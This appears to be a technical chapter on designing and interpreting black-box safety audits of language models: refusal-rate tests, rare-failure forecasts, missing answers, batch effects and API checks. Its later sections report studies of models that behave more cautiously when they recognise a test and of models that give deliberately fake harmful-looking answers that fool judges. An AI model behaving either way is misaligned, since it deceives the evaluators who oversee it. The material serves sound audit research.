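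The auditor can estimate q₁ with a *positive control*, a model known to have the fault. One option is an open model without its safety training, like those Richter and colleagues made. If the audit's requests reveal no fault in that model either, a clean result for the target is only weak evidence that the target lacks the fault. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe.

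An adaptive attack also counts as one trial, however many messages it contains. If a tester sends 100 messages, each based on the last answer, the messages are not independent. For a second trial, someone has to start over without using what the first attempt revealed.

### What passing a test for order shows

Passing a monotonicity test limits the likely share of misplaced requests, but not their severity. Suppose a moderation filter passes a test of its refuse-or-answer labels on 74 random requests. If 10% or more of all requests were misplaced, the filter would have failed at least 95% of the time. On a scale of 1,000 requests, the pass is still compatible with 99 misplaced ones. With 300 random queries, the same guarantee applies if about 2.5% or more are misplaced, or 25 of the 1,000 requests.

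An audit can easily miss a single serious error. If a filter mislabels only the most harmful of 1,000 requests, a random sample of 300 different requests includes that request 30% of the time, so the filter passes the other 70% of audits.

If 5 of the 1,000 requests are misplaced, the random-sampling formula requires 1,476 queries to guarantee 95% detection. That is more queries than there are requests, so the auditor should send every request once instead.

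When a chatbot's answers vary, the auditor compares average refusal rates, and a pass means only that any drop was small enough to be due to chance. Suppose the model refuses 105 of 150 mild requests (70%) and 108 of 150 grave ones (72%). The observed rate rises with harm, but the one-sided 95% confidence limit still allows a true drop of about 7 percentage points. In an adaptive audit, a pass in Zhou and colleagues' second game is evidence only against faults that the auditor's search would have settled on.

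### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests would almost certainly not appear in 300 queries, but a chatbot that handles a billion requests would fail this way about 10,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from near misses. They estimate each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a request all but once in 1,000 tries, the probability is 0.001.

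Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to predict the score of the riskiest request in a much larger set.

For example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If this trend continues, it falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten, to 2.25 for one request in 10,000 and 1.69 for one in 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest request in 100,000 is therefore 10^(−1.69), or about 2%.

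The forecast is reliable only if the test requests come from the same distribution as later ones and the line stays straight well beyond the data. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) add in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the test set must contain the kinds of request that turn out to be riskiest. If one rare kind of attack works far better than the rest and the test set contains none, the line describes only the other requests.

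Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 chemical and biological dangers, using two Claude models and versions of those models with only basic training. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more.

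In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one harmful sentence from the probabilities the model gave to each word. An auditor who only sees answers can't do that. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each request and looked for a key term. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, but even a test set of 100 requests would take 10,000 answers. With 300 queries, the auditor could estimate the elicitation probabilities of three requests this way.

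Later checks have had mixed results. On real user prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven open models. On most other measures, such as answer length and an automatic toxicity score, the forecasts were too high on average. For a similar offensive-word score on a wider set of prompts, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Because the forecasts can be too low or too high, an auditor can't correct them by adding a standard safety margin.

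Other methods find rare failures by making them more common during the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions (2026)* describes how to estimate harm probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference, but making that version requires access to the model's internal activations.

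*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour with only black-box access and as few as 200 queries. The method finds, for example, the most extreme tenth of answers, then searches among similar prompts for the most extreme tenth of those, and so on. Three such steps reach an event with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The method was tested on overlong and repetitive answers, not refusals. The probabilities refer to artificial prompts built with the help of a second model, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

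A developer can make tests more like real use by replaying past conversations with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI and compared their predictions with what happened after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, they correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. But overall, their estimates for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Their worst estimate was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", which actually occurred in 35.2 per 100,000. Outside auditors can replay public conversations instead, which Williams and colleagues found less accurate but still informative.

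### Wording the claim

An audit report should give the number of independent queries, the number of failures and the source of the requests, and its claims should not go beyond what the test design supports. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers in a category where harm may occur once in 10,000 answers, Kaur recommends claiming an upper bound of 1 in 174 on the rate of harmful answers, not just reporting that none appeared. The table applies the same principle to this section's examples.

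| Result | Supported wording | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 queries | "We drew 300 requests at random from our list of 5,000 questions about poisons and found no harmful answers. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate for this list is 1%, for the version and settings we tested." | "The model does not help poisoners." |
| Refusal rates of 70% and 72% | "We did not detect a drop in refusals from mild to grave requests. Our data do not rule out a drop of up to 7 points." | "The model refuses more often as harm increases." |
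| A filter passes a test with ε = 0.1 | "If 10% or more of the labels on our scale were misplaced, our test would have found a reversal at least 95% of the time. It could easily have missed a single serious error." | "The filter handles the most harmful requests correctly." |
| An adaptive search finds nothing | "Our search found no failures in the target. It found the known fault in a control model in 9 of 10 attempts." | "Expert attackers could not break the model." |
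| A forecast from near misses | "If later requests resemble our test set and the trend continues, the riskiest of 100,000 would succeed about 2% of the time." | "No request has more than a 2% chance of success." |

"We found no evidence of a reversal" is accurate for the second result, but many readers will take it to mean that there is no reversal. Stating the largest drop consistent with the data makes that mistake less likely.

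## When answers are missing, altered or adapted to the test

The calculations so far assume that every query returns an answer and that the answers come from one unchanging system that doesn't react to being tested. If any of these assumptions fails, sending more queries usually doesn't help, so the auditor has to notice the problem and redesign the test.

### Missing answers

Some queries return nothing that a judge can score. The connection may time out, or a safety filter outside the model may block the request and return an error. Dropping these queries does little damage if they failed at random. But a filter is meant to stop harmful requests, so it will probably block seriously harmful requests more often than mild ones, including many that the model would have refused anyway.

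Suppose an auditor sends 150 mild and 150 grave requests, and a filter blocks 3 of the mild ones and 60 of the grave ones. The model refuses 88 of the remaining 147 mild requests (60%) and 40 of the remaining 90 grave ones (44%). If the auditor drops the blocked requests, the model appears to refuse grave requests less often than mild ones, by 15 points. But if the model would have refused 55 of the 60 blocked grave requests, its own refusal rate for grave requests would be 63%, higher than its rate for mild ones.

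The warning sign is that the share of missing answers differs between harm levels, here 2% for mild requests and 40% for grave ones. The auditor should therefore log every failed query with its harm level and error message, and resend those that failed for technical reasons. For the rest, they can calculate the refusal rate twice, first counting every missing answer as a refusal and then counting every one as an answer. In this example, the rate is between 59% and 61% for mild requests and between 27% and 67% for grave ones. From mild to grave requests, the refusal rate could therefore change by anything from a 34-point fall to an 8-point rise, so the auditor cannot tell whether the model refuses grave requests more often.

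### Gaps in a long harm scale

On a long scale of fixed scores, a single missing answer can hide a fault that affects half the scale. In the earlier example of swapped halves, the scores run from 501 to 1,000 at ranks 1 to 500, and from 1 to 500 at ranks 501 to 1,000. The binary-search tester finds this fault by comparing the start with rank 500. If the score at rank 500 is missing, every later comparison is between two requests in the same half, where the scores are in order, so no search finds a reversal.

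Dixit, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2016), in *Erasure-Resilient Property Testing*, designed testers that tolerate such gaps. An *erasure-resilient* tester is given only an upper limit α on the share of missing scores, and can identify which ones are missing only by querying them. It must accept if the gaps can be filled so that the whole scale is monotone. It must reject if, however the gaps are filled, at least a fraction ε of the remaining scores would have to change to make the scale monotone.

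Their tester for a single scale chooses the splitting points of each search at random. If a chosen score is missing, the tester draws another from the same stretch of the scale. In the example above, about 69% of searches would then find a reversal. The tester works for any α below 1, and the number of queries grows with log n / (ε(1 − α)). If 40% of the scores are missing, the tester uses about 1.7 times as many queries as it would on a complete scale.

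Missing scores are harder to handle in grids. Dixit and colleagues' tester for d attributes requires α to be at most ε/(970d). With two attributes and ε = 0.1, that allows one missing score in 19,400, so a 30 by 30 grid could have none. The tester compares only requests that differ in a single attribute, and missing scores can hide every reversal between such requests. In the earlier example of a reversal between harm 3, detail 2 and harm 8, detail 6, the tester may not detect the problem if the scores at harm 8, detail 2 and at harm 3, detail 6 are both missing.

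In 2025, Chandramouleeswaran and colleagues removed this limit with a tester that works for any missing fraction δ below 1. The number of queries is at most on the order of

log^O(d) n × log²(1/ε) / (ε(1 − δ)),

so the power of log n now grows with the number of attributes. This is a theoretical advance that doesn't help with a small grid. If the power is 2, the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, a 30 by 30 grid with ε = 0.1 and 40% of scores missing would take about 4,400 queries, and the grid has only 900 requests.

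Random sampling is more practical, because Dixit and colleagues show that many testers that use it are easy to adapt to missing answers. On a single scale with refuse-or-answer labels, the auditor needs 74 labels for ε = 0.1, so if 40% of answers are missing, they would send about 123 queries. But a pass covers only the requests that received an answer. If a filter blocks the 400 most harmful of 1,000 requests, the auditor has tested only the other 600.

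### A filter in front of the model

A filter may also return a polite message that reads like the model's own refusal, but outsiders can often tell the two apart. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) report a black-box method that distinguished filter blocks from model refusals on new prompts with an average F1 score of 98%. The F1 score combines the share of reported blocks that were real with the share of real blocks the method found.

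Counting a filter's blocks as model refusals can reverse an audit's result. Suppose a model refuses 60% of mild requests and 45% of grave ones, and a filter independently blocks 5% of mild requests and 50% of grave ones. Users then get no answer to 62% of mild requests and about 73% of grave ones. These combined figures hide the fact that the model itself refuses mild requests more often than grave ones.

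If the audit's claim is about what users of a product can obtain, the auditor should treat the filter and the model as one system and count a block as a refusal. If the claim is about the model alone, the auditor should treat blocked requests as missing answers and report a range, because it is unknown how the model would have responded. The distinction matters when some customers can use the model without the filter, or when the developer needs to decide whether to retrain the model or adjust the filter. The two approaches can give opposite results, so the auditor should choose one before sending the first query.

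### Answers that change while the audit runs

Providers usually process several customers' requests together in a *batch*. The size of the batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors and occasionally changes which word the model picks. Even at temperature 0, a model might therefore refuse a request when the service is quiet and answer the same request when it is busy.

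Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often a model's answers change with batch size. In the first of four studies, three open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters received the same prompts in batches of different sizes. Automatic scoring found a changed label in 0.51% of comparisons on safety prompts and 0.14% on ordinary test questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be genuine. The rest were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer had misclassified. This lowers the estimated rate of real changes to about 0.16%.

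A second study covered 15 models. Safety labels changed in 0 to 2.39% of comparisons, depending on the model. Overall, they changed about as often as labels on ordinary questions. Changing the batch size turned an answer into a refusal in 159 cases and a refusal into an answer in 81. To check the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 of the cases that had changed in the first study. The label changed again in 22 of them with standard software, and in none with software whose calculations do not depend on the batch.

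Only one person read the 63 cases, and large commercial systems may behave differently from these small models. But 0.16% of a 300-query audit is about half an answer, so the effect would have to be many times larger to matter. An auditor can guard against it by randomising the order of harm levels, so that busy periods affect them all equally.

Random order also protects against a more serious problem, an unannounced update. Suppose a developer changes a model halfway through an audit, and its refusal rate falls from 60% to 45% at every harm level. If the auditor sent all the mild requests first, the update would look like a 15-point reversal, with mild requests refused more often than harmful ones. If the auditor mixed the levels, both would average about 52.5%.

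To detect such an update, the auditor can repeat a few *anchor requests*. For example, they could send ten anchors three times each at the start of the audit and again at the end, using 60 of the 300 queries. Both rounds contain the same requests, so only variation between runs of the same request adds random error to the comparison. With the earlier within-request variance of 0.08, the standard error of the change in refusal rate is √(2 × 0.08/30), or 7.3 points. The auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 20 points, but would often miss a smaller one.

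Comparing the full text of the answers can reveal changes that don't affect the refusal rate. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. If the anchors show a change, the auditor should analyse the answers from before and after it separately. Unlike a recheck after an announced update, this comparison doesn't show when the change happened, so it is worth repeating the anchors midway through the audit as well.

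### When the model recognises a test

A model may recognise that a message is part of a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave more cautiously as a result. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied this in Qwen3-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They chose the 55 harmful requests that had produced the most awareness in FORTRESS, a public safety test, and ran each one 500 times. They then used GPT-5-mini to sort the runs by what Qwen3-32B had written about being tested.

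| What the model wrote in its reasoning | Share of runs | Refusal rate | Refusal rate, each request weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a test | 65.1% | 34.7% | 38.8% |
| The user is testing its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% | 48.7% |
| The user is testing its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% | 59.0% |
| A test of no stated kind | 4.0% | 77.2% | 69.8% |

The model refused far more often when it wrote that someone was testing its safety. But some requests may both look like tests and be easier to refuse. This probably explains part of the difference, since the gap between the first and third rows shrinks from 45 to 35 points when each request has equal weight. If awareness caused the whole difference, it raised the overall refusal rate on these requests from about 35% to 45%. The effect on a typical set of requests would presumably be smaller, because these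 55 were chosen for high awareness.

Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning to look for a causal effect. The wording changed how often the model complied, but the paper describes the direction of the effect inconsistently. An experiment by Aranguri and Bloom provides better causal evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that they found awareness raised refusal rates in another open model, Kimi K2.5, but it calls the evidence on how awareness affects behaviour mixed.

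An audit can fail to show that a model refuses grave requests less often than mild ones if the grave requests look more like tests. Suppose that in ordinary use a model refuses 60% of mild requests and 45% of grave ones, but refuses 80% of requests of either kind when it recognises them as tests. If it recognises 10% of the auditor's mild requests and 50% of the grave ones, the auditor will measure refusal rates of 62% and 62.5%, and will miss the 15-point difference in ordinary use.

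If the model's reasoning is visible, the auditor can count how often the reasoning mentions a test at each harm level. But the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a study in which models trained on documents about how evaluations work got better safety scores without ever mentioning a test.

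An auditor who sees only the answers can ask the raters which requests look artificial, then rewrite or drop any pair where one request looks much more like a test than the other. It also helps to base requests on real conversations and to avoid well-known test sets.

### Answers that only look harmful

Some models respond to a harmful request with an answer that sounds dangerous but is deliberately wrong. In an example from *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), the open model QwQ-32B gave instructions for making two chemicals that do not exist. A judge who sees only the text may score the answer as seriously harmful, although it is useless to an attacker.

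The first of the paper's two experiments gave over 80 models harmful requests and three options: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a false answer. Many models often chose to pretend, while others, such as GPT-5 and Kimi-K2, almost never did. Models from the same family differed widely, and the researchers found no clear cause. Because the instructions described pretending and gave an example of it, the results do not show how often models fake answers unprompted.

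In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write convincing but harmless fakes and scored the results with eight widely used judges. The fakes fooled all eight, and more capable models generally wrote more convincing ones. Even StrongREJECT and HarmScore, two judges designed to distinguish accurate help from mere compliance, could not reliably tell the fakes from harmful answers. This differs from ordinary judge error because the model wrote the answer to mislead.

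Fake answers can make a model look less safe on grave requests than on mild ones when the opposite is true. Suppose a model refuses 60% of mild requests and gives real help with the other 40%. It refuses 45% of grave requests, gives fake help with 20%, and gives real help with 35%. A judge who mistakes the fake help for real help will rate 60% of the responses to mild requests and 45% of the responses to grave ones as safe. The correct figures are 60% and 65%, because the fake help should count as safe.

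The researchers could detect fakes from the model's internal activations, but a black-box auditor cannot see these. Instead, the auditor can have a specialist check a sample of the answers the judge called harmful, drawn from each harm level. Errors that the specialist spots quickly, such as invented substances, suggest that the harm scores are unreliable. The auditor can also include some requests whose answers are easy to verify. If the specialist can't tell whether an answer would work, the report should describe it as apparent help. The refusal rate is still correct in such cases, since the model did not openly refuse.

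### Checking an API against a trusted copy

Companies often offer other developers' open models through an *API*, an interface that lets customers' programs send queries. A provider might quietly replace the model with a cheaper, compressed version, or add a hidden system prompt. If it could recognise an auditor's queries, it might use the genuine model only for those. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose a check that uses ordinary-looking queries.

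1. Take 100 prompts from real conversations and send each one to the API once.
2. Run each prompt 100 times on a trusted copy of the model.
3. Score every answer by how predictable its words are to the trusted copy. The copy ranks all possible next words by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the words in the answer.
4. For each prompt, find the percentile of the API's score among the 100 scores from the copy.

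If the API serves the same model, every percentile is equally likely, so about a tenth of the answers should fall in each tenth of the range. If it serves a model that picks less predictable words, the percentiles will bunch near the top. Zhu and colleagues measure the departure from an even spread with the *Cramér–von Mises statistic*,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²,

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest percentile. A large value means that the two models probably differ.

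The test needs the trusted copy both to rank the words and to show how much the scores normally vary. An outside auditor can therefore use the test on open models, but not on Claude or GPT-5.5, whose developers do not release the weights.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that diverted between none and all of their queries to an altered model, and averaged the test's power over that range. Average power was 0.86 to 0.90 when a hidden system prompt told the model to ignore its safety rules. It was 0.39 to 0.64 for models compressed to 4 bits per weight, and at most 0.13 for models compressed to 8 bits, which are closer to the original. The test also found a difference in 96% and 99% of trials on two companies' versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Different software or settings could also change the answers, so this doesn't prove that the companies were dishonest. Zhu and colleagues have not tried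 the test on a provider that knows how the test works.

In an audit of refusals, the auditor can run thousands of harmful requests on the trusted copy without using the query budget, then use 100 ordinary prompts to check that the API behaves the same way. But ordinary prompts may not reveal a filter or system prompt that affects only harmful requests. The auditor should therefore also send some of the harmful requests to the API and compare its refusal rate with the copy's.

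### When the provider reacts to each query

Property testing has a theory for the worst case, in which an opponent watches the audit and interferes after every answer. In the *online* model, the opponent knows all the scores, including those the auditor hasn't seen, and may erase t of them after each query.

In the earlier scale, neighbouring requests have swapped scores. When the auditor queries one request in a swapped pair, the opponent erases the other's score, so the auditor never sees a reversal. *Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures* (2021) proves that with one erasure per query, no tester can check whether scores with many possible values are in order, however many queries it sends. Refuse-or-answer labels can still be tested with a number of queries proportional to 1/ε. When these labels are far from monotone, many refusals of mild requests each form a reversal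 with many answers to grave requests, and the opponent cannot erase them all.

Ben-Eliezer, Kelman and colleagues (2023), in *Property Testing with Online Adversaries*, studied testing when the opponent makes fewer than one erasure per query. Their results depend on whether the opponent can save erasures for later. If it can, testing is possible when t is below a constant times ε, and takes on the order of log(εn)/ε queries. When t is above a larger constant times ε, no number of queries is enough. Both results also hold if the opponent changes scores instead of erasing them.

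The limit depends on ε because the opponent needs to act only when a query lands in a swapped pair. If 100 pairs of neighbours are swapped on a scale of 1,000, for example, ε is 0.1 and a random query lands in a swapped pair one time in five, so one erasure for every five queries is enough to defeat the test. An opponent who must erase at a fixed rate is weaker. At any rate below one erasure per query, the auditor can sometimes send two queries in a row without interference, so testing remains possible.

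The auditor can restore testability by sending requests in pairs, so that the opponent sees neither request until both have been answered. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that the auditor can then tolerate a number of erasures between pairs proportional to ε²n / log²(εn), without increasing the order of the number of queries. This helps most on very long scales. With ε = 0.1, base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, the formula gives about 36 erasures for a scale of a million requests but only 0.2 for a scale of 1,000.

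*Online versus Offline Adversaries in Property Testing* (2024) shows that an opponent who reacts to queries can be harder or easier to deal with than answers missing from the start, depending on the property the auditor is testing.

Few providers would go to great lengths to mislead an auditor. A provider is more likely to fix each failure as soon as it hears of it, so that nobody can reproduce the result. The auditor can avoid this by sending both requests in a pair at the same time, saving every answer with its date and model version, and reporting ordinary failures only after the last query. If a failure puts people in immediate danger, the auditor should report it at once, even if that spoils the audit.
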